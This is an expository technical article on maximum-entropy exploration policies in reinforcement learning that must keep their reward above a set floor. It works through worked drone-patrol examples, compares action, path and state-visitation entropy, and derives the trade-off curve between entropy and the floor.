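# Exploring as widely as possible above a performance floor: maximum-entropy policies with a minimum-reward constraint

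## Exploration, entropy and the performance floor

Entropy maximization under a minimum-reward constraint is the problem of making an agent behave as variedly as possible while keeping its average performance above a set minimum, the performance floor. For example, a drone might patrol a region in a humanitarian crisis where food convoys may be attacked. The operator needs it to survey enough ground each day but also wants its route to vary, because anyone who watches a fixed route for a week can plan around it. Maximizing coverage alone would make the drone repeat its best route, while flying at random would use most of its battery over ground that doesn't need surveying. The operator therefore wants the most varied flying that still achieves, say, 90 per cent of the best possible coverage.

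The drone example comes from *Security in Multiagent Systems by Policy Randomization* (Paruchuri, Tambe and colleagues, 2006), which is about security, but the same mathematics applies to an agent that varies its behaviour in order to learn. *A Constrained Randomized Shortest-Paths Framework for Optimal Exploration* (Lebichot, Guex and colleagues, 2018) describes two other uses. Spreading traffic over several roads reduces congestion, and a game designer can adjust the strength of a computer opponent by randomizing its moves.

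### Markov decision processes, policies and occupancy

The standard model of sequential choice is the Markov decision process (MDP). It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each action in each state. Suppose the drone's region has two halves, East and West, and every hour the drone either stays or crosses over. In an hour, the drone surveys 10 square kilometres that the operator needs if it is over East, but nothing useful if it is over West, because the operator already has maps of West. East and West are the states, staying and crossing are the actions, and the useful square kilometres surveyed are the reward.

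A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The expected return of a policy $\pi$, written $J(\pi)$, is the total reward it earns on average. On a task with no end, that total could be infinite, so many authors discount it. For example, *Off-Policy Maximum Entropy RL with Future State and Action Visitation Measures* (2024) multiplies the reward at step $t$ by $\gamma^t$, with $\gamma$ below 1. Others use the average reward per step, which is simpler for the drone. Going to East and staying there earns 10 an hour, while tossing a fair coin every hour to decide whether to stay or cross earns 5.

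The occupancy measure of a policy is the expected number of times, or the share of time, that the policy takes each action in each state. The coin-tossing drone spends a quarter of its hours on each of the four combinations (staying in East, crossing from East, and the same two for West). Expected return is linear in these numbers: multiply each share by its reward and add up. One can also go back from shares to policy. As *Compositional Planning for Logically Constrained Multi-Agent Markov Decision Processes* (2024) sets out, the probability of action $a$ in state $s$ is

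$$\pi(a|s) = \frac{x(s,a)}{\sum_b x(s,b)},$$

where $x(s,a)$ is the occupancy of that pair. Not every table of shares is possible, since in the long run the drone cannot leave East more often than it returns. Such conditions are linear too, and the occupancy measures that meet them form a convex polytope, a solid with flat faces and corners, as *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains.

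### Why the best policy is usually predictable

A linear quantity over a polytope reaches its maximum at a corner, and the corners here correspond to deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. More simply, a policy that mixes two actions in a state earns a weighted average of what each would earn, so it never beats the better action and matches it only when the two tie.

The reward-maximizing drone therefore stays over East for ever and collects data only on staying there. If a flood cuts the roads in the West, the drone cannot find out. The occupancy measure also does not determine what the drone should do in the West. *Optimization Frameworks & Learning Algorithms for Discrete-Time Mean Field Games* (2026) notes that any action in a state with zero occupancy is compatible with the measure. If a gust carried the drone over the border, its optimal shares would therefore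 be equally consistent with flying back and with circling there uselessly for ever.

Uniformly random behaviour has the opposite defect. The two-state drone loses only half its return this way, but the loss can be much larger. If a survey site lies behind ten junctions, each with one right and one wrong turn and no way back, a drone that chooses at random reaches the site on average once in 1,024 flights, so it collects plenty of data about wrong turns but almost none about the site.

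### Entropy and the statement of the problem

Shannon entropy measures how uncertain the outcome of a random choice is. For outcomes with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_n$ it is

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log_2 p_i,$$

in bits. A fair coin has entropy $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 1 = 1$ bit. A coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time has $0.9 \times 0.152 + 0.1 \times 3.322 \approx 0.469$ bits, a little under half as much. A two-headed coin has none.

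A policy amounts to one such coin, or die, for each state. Paruchuri and colleagues weighted the entropy of the choice in each state by how often the agent visits that state, and added up. This is the action entropy. (Other authors put the entropy of whole paths, or of the states visited, in its place.) With $H(\pi)$ for the entropy and $E_{\min}$ for the floor, the problem is

$$\max_{\pi} \; H(\pi) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi) \ge E_{\min}.$$

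The two-state drone problem can be solved by hand. If the floor is 9 square kilometres an hour, 90 per cent of the maximum, the drone must spend at least 90 per cent of its hours over East. To an observer who knows nothing else, its next position is then at most as uncertain as the toss of a coin that lands heads 90 per cent of the time, which has an entropy of 0.469 bits. Knowing the current position cannot increase this uncertainty, so no policy that meets the floor can have an entropy rate above 0.469 bits an hour. The policy that reaches this limit puts the drone over East in the next hour with probability 0.9, wherever it is now. Of all hourly transitions, 81 per cent are then stays in East, 9 per cent are crossings in each direction and 1 per cent are stays in West.

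The slack, the gap between the best return and the floor, is 1 square kilometre an hour here. It allows almost half of the greatest possible entropy, and the drone now spends a tenth of its time in the West. The entropy is zero at a floor of 10, but once the floor drops to 5 the constraint no longer affects the optimal policy, which is the fair coin.

### Random actions and entropy bonuses

People who train agents usually get variety by other means, such as the ε-greedy rule. With a small probability ε, the agent picks an action uniformly at random, and otherwise it takes the action that looks best. The rule is simple, but it makes the agent as likely to choose a useless alternative as a nearly perfect one.

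Suppose the drone makes a single choice among three routes, which survey 10, 9 and 0 square kilometres, and must average 9. The ε-greedy rule meets this requirement with ε at about 27 per cent, which gives the routes probabilities of 82, 9 and 9 per cent and an entropy of 0.87 bits. The maximum-entropy solution has the same average, but its probabilities are 52, 42 and 6 per cent and its entropy is 1.25 bits. Nearly all of its variety comes from the second route, which surveys only 1 square kilometre less than the best. *Adaptive Decision Making via Entropy Minimization* derives the ε-greedy probabilities from the opposite principle, in which the agent gives up a fixed amount of expected utility and then minimizes entropy.

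The value of ε also doesn't determine the return. If a drone flies along a cliff for a hundred steps with an ε of 1 per cent, it takes at least one random action on 63 per cent of flights, and how much this reduces the return depends on how dangerous the cliff is.

The other device is a bonus for entropy. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, write the usual objective as

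$$J_\alpha(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(s_t,a_t) + \alpha H(\pi(\cdot|s_t))\big)\right],$$

where the temperature $\alpha$ is the weight on entropy. Bolland, Lambrechts and Ernst (2026), in *Maximum-Entropy Exploration with Future State-Action Visitation Measures*, describe such a bonus as an intrinsic reward, one that the agent earns on top of what the task pays. The bonus is a close relative of the floor. In the three-route example, a temperature of about 4.55 (with entropy in natural logarithms) gives exactly the 52, 42 and 6 per cent above.

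The two methods differ in which number the designer sets. A designer who sets the temperature $\alpha$ finds out only afterwards what return the policy earns, while one who sets a floor chooses the minimum return in advance. If fog cut the yield of every route to a tenth, the routes would survey 1, 0.9 and 0 square kilometres. At the same temperature, the drone would then choose almost uniformly, and its average would fall to 68 per cent of the best route's yield. A floor of 90 per cent would still keep the average at or above 90 per cent of the best.

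In longer tasks, the entropy bonus can lead the agent to the wrong state, not just to the wrong amount of randomness. Zhang and colleagues built a small example in which the first action leads to either a good state or a bad one. In the good state, actions range from −1 to 1. Those between −0.1 and 0.1 earn a final reward of 1, and all others earn −20. In the bad state, every action earns −1. The agent should go to the good state and stay within the narrow range, but that requires low entropy, whereas in the bad state it can act at random without losing any more reward. With $\alpha = 1$, reward and bonus together come to roughly −0.6 for the good state and −0.3 for the bad one. Soft actor-critic (SAC), a leading maximum-entropy algorithm, learned to choose the bad state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which Zhang and colleagues used to represent methods without the entropy objective,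 learned to choose the good one.

The wrong choice is optimal under the objective with the bonus, so exploring for longer would not correct it. Zhang and colleagues also proved that any MDP with continuous actions can be extended so that the bonus favours a policy as bad as the worst in the original, while the true optimum keeps its value. How often real tasks have that structure has to be tested empirically. In their simulations, SAC did worse than PPO on a fast vehicle, a quadrotor and a four-legged robot. It did better on three other tasks, including the standard Hopper benchmark, where the same bias towards high-entropy states got it past poor local solutions. In the toy example, any floor above zero would rule out always going to the bad state, because that branch always ends in a loss.

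### Two origins in 2006

Paruchuri and colleagues stated the problem in the form above in May 2006. They assumed that nobody could model the adversary's aims or payoffs, so they could not solve a game in the ordinary way and instead made the agent hard to predict. The mission planner sets the floor anywhere from zero to the maximum achievable reward. When the floor is at the maximum, the solution is the most random of the reward-maximizing policies, which is deterministic unless there are ties. On ten simulated patrol problems with 28 to 40 states, the drone could reach full entropy once the floor was lowered to about half the maximum reward. They also gave faster approximate algorithms because they believed the exact problem was non-convex. Savas, Ornik and colleagues later corrected that claim in *Entropy Maximization for Markov Decision Processes Under Temporal Logic Constraints* (2018).

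The same year a group at the Université de Louvain came at the trade-off from the other side. Achbany, Fouss and colleagues (2006), in *Optimal Tuning of Continual Online Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, had no adversary in mind. Their agent travels to a goal through a network whose costs may change, and if it only ever takes the best known path it never notices that another has become cheaper. They therefore fixed the amount of exploration and minimized the expected cost. For each state $k$ the designer chooses an entropy $E_k$, between zero and the logarithm of the number of available actions. The optimal policy then has the form

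$$\pi_k(i) = \frac{\exp\left[-\theta_k\,(c(k,i) + V(k'_i))\right]}{\sum_j \exp\left[-\theta_k\,(c(k,j) + V(k'_j))\right]},$$

where $c(k,i)$ is the cost of action $i$, $k'_i$ is the state it leads to and $V$ is the expected cost from there to the goal. This is a Boltzmann distribution: cheaper actions are more likely, and $\theta_k$ governs how much more.

Given the current estimates of $V$, the algorithm finds the $\theta_k$ that produces the required entropy in each state. A simple search is enough because entropy falls steadily as $\theta_k$ rises. The algorithm then recomputes $V$ under the new probabilities and repeats both steps until nothing changes. With zero entropy everywhere, the procedure reduces to Bellman's equations, the classical method for shortest paths, and with maximum entropy it gives a blind random walk. Achbany and colleagues proved that it converges to a local minimum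 when the costs do not change, but left open whether other local minima exist.

The journal version, *Tuning continual exploration in reinforcement learning* (2008), extended the method to discounted problems and reported that it beat ε-greedy in simple simulations. Boltzmann choice is optimal here in the sense that it minimizes cost at a given entropy. This does not show that it is a good way to discover unknown values, and *Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (2017) noted that there was still virtually no theory on that question.

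The Louvain formulation and the performance floor give the same policy for the two-state drone. Fixing the entropy at 0.469 bits in both states and maximizing the return yields the 90/10 policy, with its return of 9 square kilometres an hour. The two approaches differ when some states are more dangerous than others. Suppose the patrol also passes through a narrow valley where any deviation wrecks the drone. Requiring equal entropy in every state forces the drone to move randomly in the valley. A floor lets it fly through the valley without deviating and vary its actions elsewhere, and nobody has to mark the valley in advance.

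Later work fixed the amount of exploration over whole paths rather than in each state. Building on *Randomized shortest-path problems* (Saerens, Fouss and colleagues, 2009), Lebichot and colleagues minimize expected cost at a fixed relative entropy of paths, which measures how far the agent's distribution over paths departs from that of a reference random walk. In reinforcement learning, *Mind Your Entropy* (2025) maximizes reward while adjusting the temperature during training to keep the entropy of the entire trajectory fixed, so the agent can act more randomly where doing so reduces reward least.

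## What is made diverse: actions, paths or visited states

Besides action entropy, the $H(\pi)$ in the problem above can stand for the randomness of the agent's whole path, which Savas and colleagues used, or for the evenness of its visits to states, which *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* (2018) proposed. With the same slack, an agent can behave very differently depending on which of these it maximizes. (A set of policies can also be diverse because its members differ from one another, which is a separate subject.)

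### The three formulas

Written as a formula, action entropy is

$$H_{\text{action}}(\pi) = -\sum_s x(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s) \log_2 \pi(a|s),$$

where $x(s)$ is the expected number of visits to state $s$.

Path entropy treats the whole sequence of states as one random outcome. If the agent follows path $\tau$ with probability $P_\pi(\tau)$, then

$$H_{\text{path}}(\pi) = -\sum_\tau P_\pi(\tau) \log_2 P_\pi(\tau) = \sum_s x(s)\, L(s), \qquad L(s) = -\sum_{s'} P_\pi(s'|s) \log_2 P_\pi(s'|s).$$

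The second form, which Savas and colleagues use, avoids listing every path. $L(s)$ is the uncertainty about the next state, so the formula matches the one for action entropy, with the next state replacing the next action. If two buttons have the same effect, choosing between them at random adds action entropy but no path entropy. Gusty wind can add path entropy even when the agent's actions are fixed. The two entropies are equal when each action available in a state leads with certainty to a different next state.

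State-visitation entropy ignores the order of events and looks only at the share of time $d(s)$ that the agent spends in each state:

$$H_{\text{visit}}(\pi) = -\sum_s d(s) \log_2 d(s).$$

A small example shows how the three differ. A drone leaves its base for a two-hour flight. The northern route takes it over sector A in the first hour and sector B in the second. On the southern route, the wind blows it over C or D with equal probability, and it then flies over E. The operator can choose only the probability of going north.

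| Quantity maximized | Probability of north | Action entropy (bits) | Path entropy (bits) | Visitation entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Action entropy | 0.50 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 2.250 |
| Path entropy | 0.33 | 0.918 | 1.585 | 2.252 |
| State-visitation entropy | 0.41 | 0.979 | 1.564 | 2.272 |

Action entropy does not depend on the wind, so it is greatest when the policy chooses each route with equal probability. Path entropy is greatest when the three possible flights are equally likely, and since two of them go south, the policy goes south two-thirds of the time. Visitation entropy is greatest when the policy goes south slightly less often than that, because both southern flights end over the same sector.

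The gap can be much wider on longer tasks. Suppose the drone starts in the middle of a long line of sectors and moves one sector left or right every hour for four hours. If it tosses a fair coin every hour, all 16 paths are equally likely, and path entropy and action entropy both reach their maximum of 4 bits. But it keeps doubling back and spends only 9 per cent of the flight three or more sectors from the start. If it tosses one coin at the start and keeps going in the same direction, it has only 1 bit of path entropy but spends half the flight that far out. Its visitation entropy is 3 bits, compared with 2.69 bits for the drone that tosses a coin every hour.

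Tiapkin, Belomestny and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Rates for Maximum Entropy Exploration*, proved that a random walk, choosing uniformly among the actions in every state, maximizes path entropy when the outcome of every action is certain and the length of the task is fixed. They count the actions as part of the path. Visiting states evenly, by contrast, can require very unequal action probabilities. Adamczyk, Kamoski and Kulkarni (2026), in *Maximum Entropy Exploration Without the Rollouts*, computed a policy for even visits in a small grid with a cliff, where stepping over the edge sends the agent back to the start. The policy was highly non-uniform because the agent has to steer away from the cliff to continue exploring.

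The entropies also differ in how one can maximize them. Action and path entropy are sums of terms that the agent collects at each step, so one can treat them like a reward. Visitation entropy has no such fixed reward, because the value of visiting a state depends on how often the agent already visits it. The algorithm in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration* therefore works in rounds. In each round, it estimates how often the current mixture of policies visits each state, which is difficult in large problems, and sets a higher reward for rarely visited states. It then finds a policy that does well on that reward and adds it to the mixture with a small weight.

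### How to count visits

Researchers compute visitation entropy in different ways. The figures above come from averaging the distribution of the drone's position over the whole flight, then taking the entropy. Tiapkin and colleagues instead take the entropy at each step and add up the results. Applying their sum to the drone's position reverses the ranking, with 6.3 bits for the drone that tosses a coin every hour and 4 bits for the one that keeps going. Tiapkin and colleagues consider their version slightly more suitable when the transition probabilities change from step to step, because the visits should then be even at every step.

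Discounting is another source of disagreement. With a discount factor $\gamma$, the agent effectively looks about $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps ahead. Adamczyk and colleagues object that an exploring agent should also reach states beyond that limit, so they instead use the long-run share of time the agent spends in each state.

An average over many flights can also hide how little each flight covers. The drone that keeps going in one direction visits both sides equally often over many flights, but never both on the same flight. *Maximum State Entropy Exploration using Predecessor and Successor Representations* (2023) therefore maximizes the evenness of visits within a single trajectory. This requires a policy that depends on the path so far, because an agent can sweep an area without repetition only if it knows where it has been. In the paper's illustration, the best trajectory passes through every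 state once within the first 15 steps.

### Why equal choices can give unequal paths

Choosing actions uniformly does not maximize path entropy when some actions leave more options open than others. In an example from Savas and colleagues, the agent starts with two actions. One leads to a state with two more actions and the other leads to no further choice, so there are three paths. If the agent chooses uniformly at both states, the paths have probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the path entropy is 1.5 bits.

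The policy with the greatest path entropy takes the first action with probability 2/3 and the second with probability 1/3, then chooses uniformly at the later state. Each path now has probability 1/3, so the entropy is $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. The state-by-state formula gives the same total, because the first choice contributes 0.918 bits and the later choice contributes 1 bit on two thirds of the runs.

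The equations of Tiapkin and colleagues show where the 2/3 comes from. In bits, they are

$$Q(s,a) = H(s'|s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log_2 \sum_a 2^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a|s) = 2^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

$H(s'|s,a)$ is the uncertainty about where action $a$ leads, and $V(s)$ is the greatest path entropy the agent can still generate from $s$. When each action has only one possible outcome, $2^{V(s)}$ is the number of paths onward from $s$. The agent should then choose each action with probability proportional to the number of paths that begin with it, which here means two to one. On the line of sectors, the same number of paths always begin with left as with right, so the best policy is uniform.

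### When path entropy has no maximum

Many agents can return to where they were, and then path entropy may grow without limit. Suppose an agent in some state can either stay for another step or leave for good, and it leaves with probability $\delta$ each time. It spends $1/\delta$ steps there on average, and each step has the entropy of a coin with bias $\delta$. The path entropy is therefore

$$H_{\text{path}} = \frac{-(1-\delta)\log_2(1-\delta) - \delta \log_2 \delta}{\delta}.$$

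This is 2 bits for $\delta = 1/2$, 4.7 bits for 1/10, 8.1 bits for 1/100 and 11.4 bits for 1/1000. Every further tenfold reduction in $\delta$ adds about 3.3 bits. But at $\delta = 0$ the agent never leaves, so only one path is possible and the entropy is zero. For any policy that eventually leaves, one that leaves more slowly has higher entropy, so no best policy exists. Savas and colleagues call the maximum entropy unbounded in this case. The extra entropy has little value for exploration, because it comes entirely from uncertainty about *when* the agent leaves and the agent sees no additional states.

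The maximum can also be infinite. The two-state drone from the previous section patrols forever, and the 90/10 policy adds 0.469 bits of path entropy every hour. Its total path entropy is therefore infinite, as is that of every policy that keeps randomizing, so the operator cannot use the total to choose among them. The previous section used entropy per hour because it can distinguish these policies.

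Savas and colleagues proved when the maximum path entropy is finite, unbounded or infinite. The answer depends on the sets of states in which the agent can stay for ever while still being able to get from any state in the set to any other. If the agent can stay in such a set and the next state is still uncertain somewhere in it, the maximum is infinite. If staying always means following a fixed course, but the agent can leave at least one of these sets, the maximum is unbounded. In all other problems it is finite and some policy attains it. An algorithm can tell the cases apart in polynomial time. These results are for policies that use the same probabilities on every visit to a state. In some problems where such policies can only approach infinite entropy, an agent that changes its probabilities over time can reach it.

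To repair the unbounded case, one can limit the expected time. Savas and colleagues require that

$$\sum_s x(s) \le \Gamma,$$

where the sum runs over the states in which the agent has not yet settled for good. In the example with one state, $\Gamma = 10$ means that $\delta$ must be at least 1/10, so the greatest path entropy is 4.7 bits. A larger $\Gamma$ never lowers the maximum, and the problem with this limit is still a convex program.

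A performance floor doesn't always limit expected time. If the agent earns the same reward whenever it leaves, it gets the full return for every positive $\delta$, so even the highest possible floor leaves the entropy unbounded. If the agent instead loses one unit of reward at each step, a floor on the return is equivalent to a limit on expected time. Before maximizing path entropy above a floor, a designer should therefore check that delay reduces the return.

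Savas and colleagues illustrate the effect of the limit with a grid world. The agent moves in its chosen direction with probability 0.7 and slips to each side with probability 0.15. It must reach a target square and stay there while avoiding trap squares. They required it to succeed with probability 1, the strictest possible floor, and the path entropy was still unbounded. The fastest policy that always succeeds needs about 14 steps on average, so they computed one maximum-entropy policy with a limit of 14 expected steps and another with a limit of 60.

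With 14 steps, the agent followed only the shortest paths and could not explore the rest of the grid. With 60, it visited different squares more often and used different routes to the target. The extra 46 steps widened coverage without lowering the probability of success. Savas and colleagues show this with maps of the expected time in each square, but only for one grid, so the comparison doesn't establish how much coverage increases with time in general.

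### Whether a maximum-entropy policy learns the most

An agent can vary its behaviour without learning much. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example with three states. The agent begins at START and chooses TEST or RANDOM, then moves to state 0 or state 1 and stays there. It does not know which of two possible worlds it is in. TEST leads to state 0 in world 0 and to state 1 in world 1, while RANDOM leads to either state with equal probability in both worlds. The agent can therefore learn which world it is in by choosing TEST once, but it learns nothing about this from choosing RANDOM.

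Let $p$ be the probability of choosing TEST. In world 0, the discounted shares of time are $1-\gamma$ at START, $\gamma(1+p)/2$ in state 0 and $\gamma(1-p)/2$ in state 1. World 1 is the same with states 0 and 1 exchanged. With $h(q)$ for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $q$, the state-visitation entropy in either world is

$$H_{\text{visit}} = h(\gamma) + \gamma\, h\!\left(\frac{1+p}{2}\right).$$

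The entropy of a coin is greatest when it is fair, so visitation entropy is greatest at $p = 0$, where the agent never chooses TEST. With $\gamma = 0.9$, always choosing RANDOM gives 1.37 bits and always choosing TEST gives 0.47. The agent that maximizes visitation entropy therefore can't predict where TEST would have led any better than chance.

This happens because TEST always has the same outcome within each world, so choosing it makes the visits less even. The agent is uncertain about which world it is in, but the entropy formula measures only how it moves. If we average the visits over both worlds with equal weight before taking the entropy, the shares are $1-\gamma$, $\gamma/2$ and $\gamma/2$ whatever $p$ is, so every policy has the same entropy. The agent then has no reason to avoid TEST or to choose it.

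The other entropies do not solve the problem. The entropy of the sequence of states is $h((1+p)/2)$, which is also greatest at $p = 0$. Maximizing action entropy makes the agent choose TEST half the time, but only because it treats both actions alike. If the path includes actions as well as states, its entropy is greatest when TEST has probability 1/3. Viteri and colleagues also got 1/3 in a five-state example when they maximized the sum of action entropy and transition entropy. A performance floor makes no difference if TEST and RANDOM earn the same reward, since every policy then meets it.

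Viteri and colleagues compare policies without relying on an entropy, by asking what someone could reconstruct from the agent's records. Someone who has the result of TEST can toss a coin to imitate the records of an agent that chose RANDOM. The reverse is impossible, so TEST is strictly better exploration.

The example is limited because the choice at START is irreversible, which makes a bad choice as harmful as it can be. The result also concerns the best policy under the objective, and Viteri and colleagues point out that an agent may collect further evidence while learning that policy. A learner that tries both actions during training would see where TEST leads before settling on RANDOM. Still, searching longer for the optimal policy would not help, because that policy is itself uninformative.

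### Random noise as a distraction

Other rewards for novelty have the same weakness. In another example from Viteri and colleagues, a machine has an alarm that rings once after an unknown delay or never rings. At the start, the agent can either inspect the machine to learn whether the alarm will ever ring, or keep a display running that shows random digits and colours. Several standard rewards for rare or surprising observations are higher for running the display, although the agent already knows exactly how random it is. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, and Adamczyk and colleagues acknowledge that their method for evening out visits is not well suited to it.

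In *CIG*, Joseph, Fechner and colleagues (2026) tested seven exploration methods on twelve simulated tasks, five of which added a random signal that depended on the agent's actions. APT, a method based on state entropy, almost never succeeded in the three mazes with this noise. It did well without the noise. In one maze it succeeded about twice as often as CIG, their proposed method, and in another the two were comparable.

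CIG and the older method Plan2Explore still succeeded despite the noise. Both train several models to predict what happens next and reward the agent for going where the models disagree. When an outcome is random but familiar, the models all learn to predict the average, so the reward disappears. CIG also subtracts what the earlier steps of a planned path would already have revealed. Joseph and colleagues were testing their own method, with noise designed to expose the weakness of other methods and only five runs per task. But APT did well in the clean mazes and failed in the noisy ones, and that contrast does not depend on how good CIG is.

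A maximum-entropy policy therefore explores as diversely as possible only by the measure of entropy it maximizes. That may be enough. If a flood could cut any road in the drone's region and the drone would notice the flood on arrival, spreading visits evenly is a sensible way to look for it. In the TEST example, however, only one action provides any information, and spreading visits evenly misses it.

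Even visits are also not the best way to learn transition probabilities. *From Relative Entropy to Minimax* (2026) treats a version of this problem in which the average error is proportional to

$$\sum_{s,a} \frac{c(s,a)}{d(s,a)}, \qquad c(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\big(1 - P(s'|s,a)\big),$$

where $d(s,a)$ is the share of time the agent spends on action $a$ in state $s$ and $c(s,a)$ measures how random the outcome is. If the agent could choose these shares freely, they should be proportional to $\sqrt{c(s,a)}$. An action with two equally likely outcomes has $c = 0.5$, and one with a 90/10 split has $c = 0.18$, so the agent should try them in a ratio of about five to three. Random outcomes deserve more visits here because their probabilities are still unknown. For the alarm machine's display, where the agent knows the probabilities, more visits would be wasted.

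A more direct alternative is to reward information gain, the amount by which an observation changes the agent's beliefs about how its environment works. In the TEST example, TEST yields one bit of information if both worlds are equally likely beforehand, and RANDOM yields none. Viteri and colleagues proved that if there are finitely many possible worlds and the agent gives each a positive probability, maximizing the total information gain never selects a policy that another available policy strictly beats. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) explains that the agent has to maintain a probability distribution over possible environments, which takes a lot of computation and is hard to do when the agent sees the world through camera images.

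## How much variety a given floor allows, and how to compute it

After choosing which entropy to maximize, a designer must decide how high to set the floor. If the designer knows the transition probabilities and the rewards, they can compute the greatest entropy possible at each floor. Plotting that entropy against the floor gives the trade-off curve. Paruchuri and colleagues suggested exploring this trade-off before choosing the floor.

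### The curve for a single choice

Suppose an agent chooses once among $n$ actions. Action $i$ gives a reward of $r_i$, and the agent takes it with probability $p_i$. The task is to maximize the entropy of the choice while keeping the average reward at or above a floor $E$. Using natural logarithms shortens the derivation and gives entropy in nats, where one nat is 1.443 bits.

Lagrange multipliers turn the two constraints into terms of the objective:

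$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i + \lambda\Big(\sum_i p_i r_i - E\Big) + \mu\Big(\sum_i p_i - 1\Big).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $p_i$ to zero gives $-\ln p_i - 1 + \lambda r_i + \mu = 0$, so

$$p_i = \frac{e^{\lambda r_i}}{Z}, \qquad Z = \sum_j e^{\lambda r_j}.$$

Achbany and colleagues obtained this same Boltzmann form by fixing the entropy instead of the reward. Each extra unit of reward multiplies an action's probability by $e^\lambda$. The average reward rises steadily with $\lambda$, so a simple search finds the $\lambda$ at which the average reward equals the floor.

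It takes one line to check that no other distribution does better. Let $q$ be any distribution whose average reward is at least $E$. The entropy of $q$ is never more than $-\sum_i q_i \ln p_i$ (Gibbs' inequality), and therefore

$$H(q) \le -\sum_i q_i \ln p_i = \ln Z - \lambda \sum_i q_i r_i \le \ln Z - \lambda E = H(p).$$

Suppose two of ten actions give a reward of 1 and the other eight give 0. The average reward is $2e^\lambda/(2e^\lambda + 8)$, and setting this equal to $E$ gives $e^\lambda = 4E/(1-E)$. At a floor of 0.9, $e^\lambda$ is 36, so $\lambda$ is about 3.58 and each rewarded action is 36 times as likely as each unrewarded one.

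| Floor | Probability of each paying action | Probability of each other action | Entropy (bits) | Multiplier λ (nats per unit of reward) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 3.32 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.0625 | 3.00 | 1.39 |
| 0.9 | 0.45 | 0.0125 | 1.67 | 3.58 |
| 0.99 | 0.495 | 0.00125 | 1.10 | 5.98 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0 | 1.00 | infinite |

When rewards are only 0 or 1, the whole curve has a closed form. Jiang, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Expert Guidance for Effective and Diverse Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, prove it for language models whose answers are either right or wrong. With $K$ actions that pay, $M$ that do not, and $h(E)$ for the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability $E$, the greatest entropy is

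$$H^*(E) = h(E) + E \log_2 K + (1-E)\log_2 M.$$

The three terms measure the uncertainty about whether the action earns the reward, which rewarded action it is if it does, and which unrewarded action it is if it doesn't. At a floor of 0.9, they are 0.469, 0.9 and 0.3 bits.

### The flat end and the steep end

Choosing uniformly among the ten actions earns an average reward of 0.2, so a floor at or below 0.2 has no effect. Raising the floor from 0.2 to 0.3 lowers the maximum entropy by only 0.04 bits, while raising the floor from 0.9 to 1 lowers it by 0.67 bits, about 16 times as much.

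The slope of the curve at any floor is $-\lambda$, so the multiplier $\lambda$ is the rate at which the maximum entropy falls as the floor rises. It is zero where the floor first takes effect and grows without limit as the floor approaches the maximum reward. At a floor of 0.9 it is 3.58 nats, or 5.17 bits, per unit of reward, so raising the floor by 0.01 reduces the maximum entropy by about 0.05 bits.

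A little slack near the optimum allows a lot of entropy. With slack $\delta$, the ten-action agent gains $h(\delta) + 2\delta$ bits over the 1 bit it has at the maximum. That is 6.7 bits per unit of slack when $\delta$ is 0.1, 10.1 when it is 0.01 and 13.4 when it is 0.001. An outcome of probability $\delta$ contributes $\delta \log_2(1/\delta)$ to the entropy, and the logarithm grows as the outcome becomes rarer, so the first small reductions in reward add the most entropy per unit of reward given up.

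In this example, the amount of data on zero-reward actions grows only in proportion to the slack $\delta$, however steep the entropy curve is. The agent takes one of the eight zero-reward actions in exactly a fraction $\delta$ of its choices. With a slack of 0.01, it tries each of them about once in 800 choices, so it would need about 80,000 choices to try each one 100 times.

The slack alone is also a poor guide to how much variety is available, because the rewards matter as much. If five of the ten actions had a reward of 1, a floor of 0.9 would leave 2.79 bits instead of 1.67. If two had a reward of 1 and the other eight had 0.9, choosing uniformly would average 0.92, so the same floor would have no effect.

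In longer tasks the curve is steep near the optimum for the same reason. Müller and Cayci (2024), in *Optimal Rates of Convergence for Entropy Regularization in Discounted Markov Decision Processes*, proved that when an agent maximizes reward plus a temperature $\tau$ times entropy, the reward it loses shrinks exponentially in $1/\tau$, at a rate that depends on the problem. Their lower bound matches up to a polynomial factor. Earlier bounds showed only that the loss shrinks at least in proportion to $\tau$. In the ten-action example, halving the temperature from 0.279 to 0.140 reduces the loss from 10 per cent of the reward to 0.3 per cent. Since $1/\tau$ is the multiplier, the slope near the optimum grows without limit as the slack shrinks, but slowly, roughly as the logarithm of one over the slack.

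### When a floor and a temperature are interchangeable

Apart from constants, the Lagrangian above is $H + \lambda J$. Dividing by $\lambda$ gives $J + H/\lambda$, which is reward plus an entropy bonus with temperature $1/\lambda$. A floor of 0.9 in the ten-action example therefore gives the same policy as a temperature of 0.279, and every floor between 0.2 and 1 corresponds to exactly one temperature.

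The correspondence between floors and temperatures fails at both extremes. The uniform policy is the solution for every floor up to 0.2, but no finite temperature produces it. At a temperature of zero, the objective contains only the reward, so any split between the two rewarded actions is optimal, including always taking the same one. At a floor of 1, the floor problem still maximizes entropy, so its only solution is the even split.

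The correspondence also holds only for one set of rewards and transition probabilities. If either changes, the designer has to compute a new temperature to keep the same floor, as in the example of the drone in the fog.

Whether adjusting the temperature can produce a solution for every floor also depends on the shape of the curve. Maximizing $H + \lambda J$ amounts to lowering a straight line of slope $-\lambda$ until it touches the curve. If part of the curve sagged inwards, no such line could touch it there. Adjusting the temperature would make the solution jump from one side of the sag to the other, and no temperature would produce the solutions for the floors in between. The curve for a single choice never sags. Whether the curve for an MDP can sag depends on whether the optimization problem is convex.

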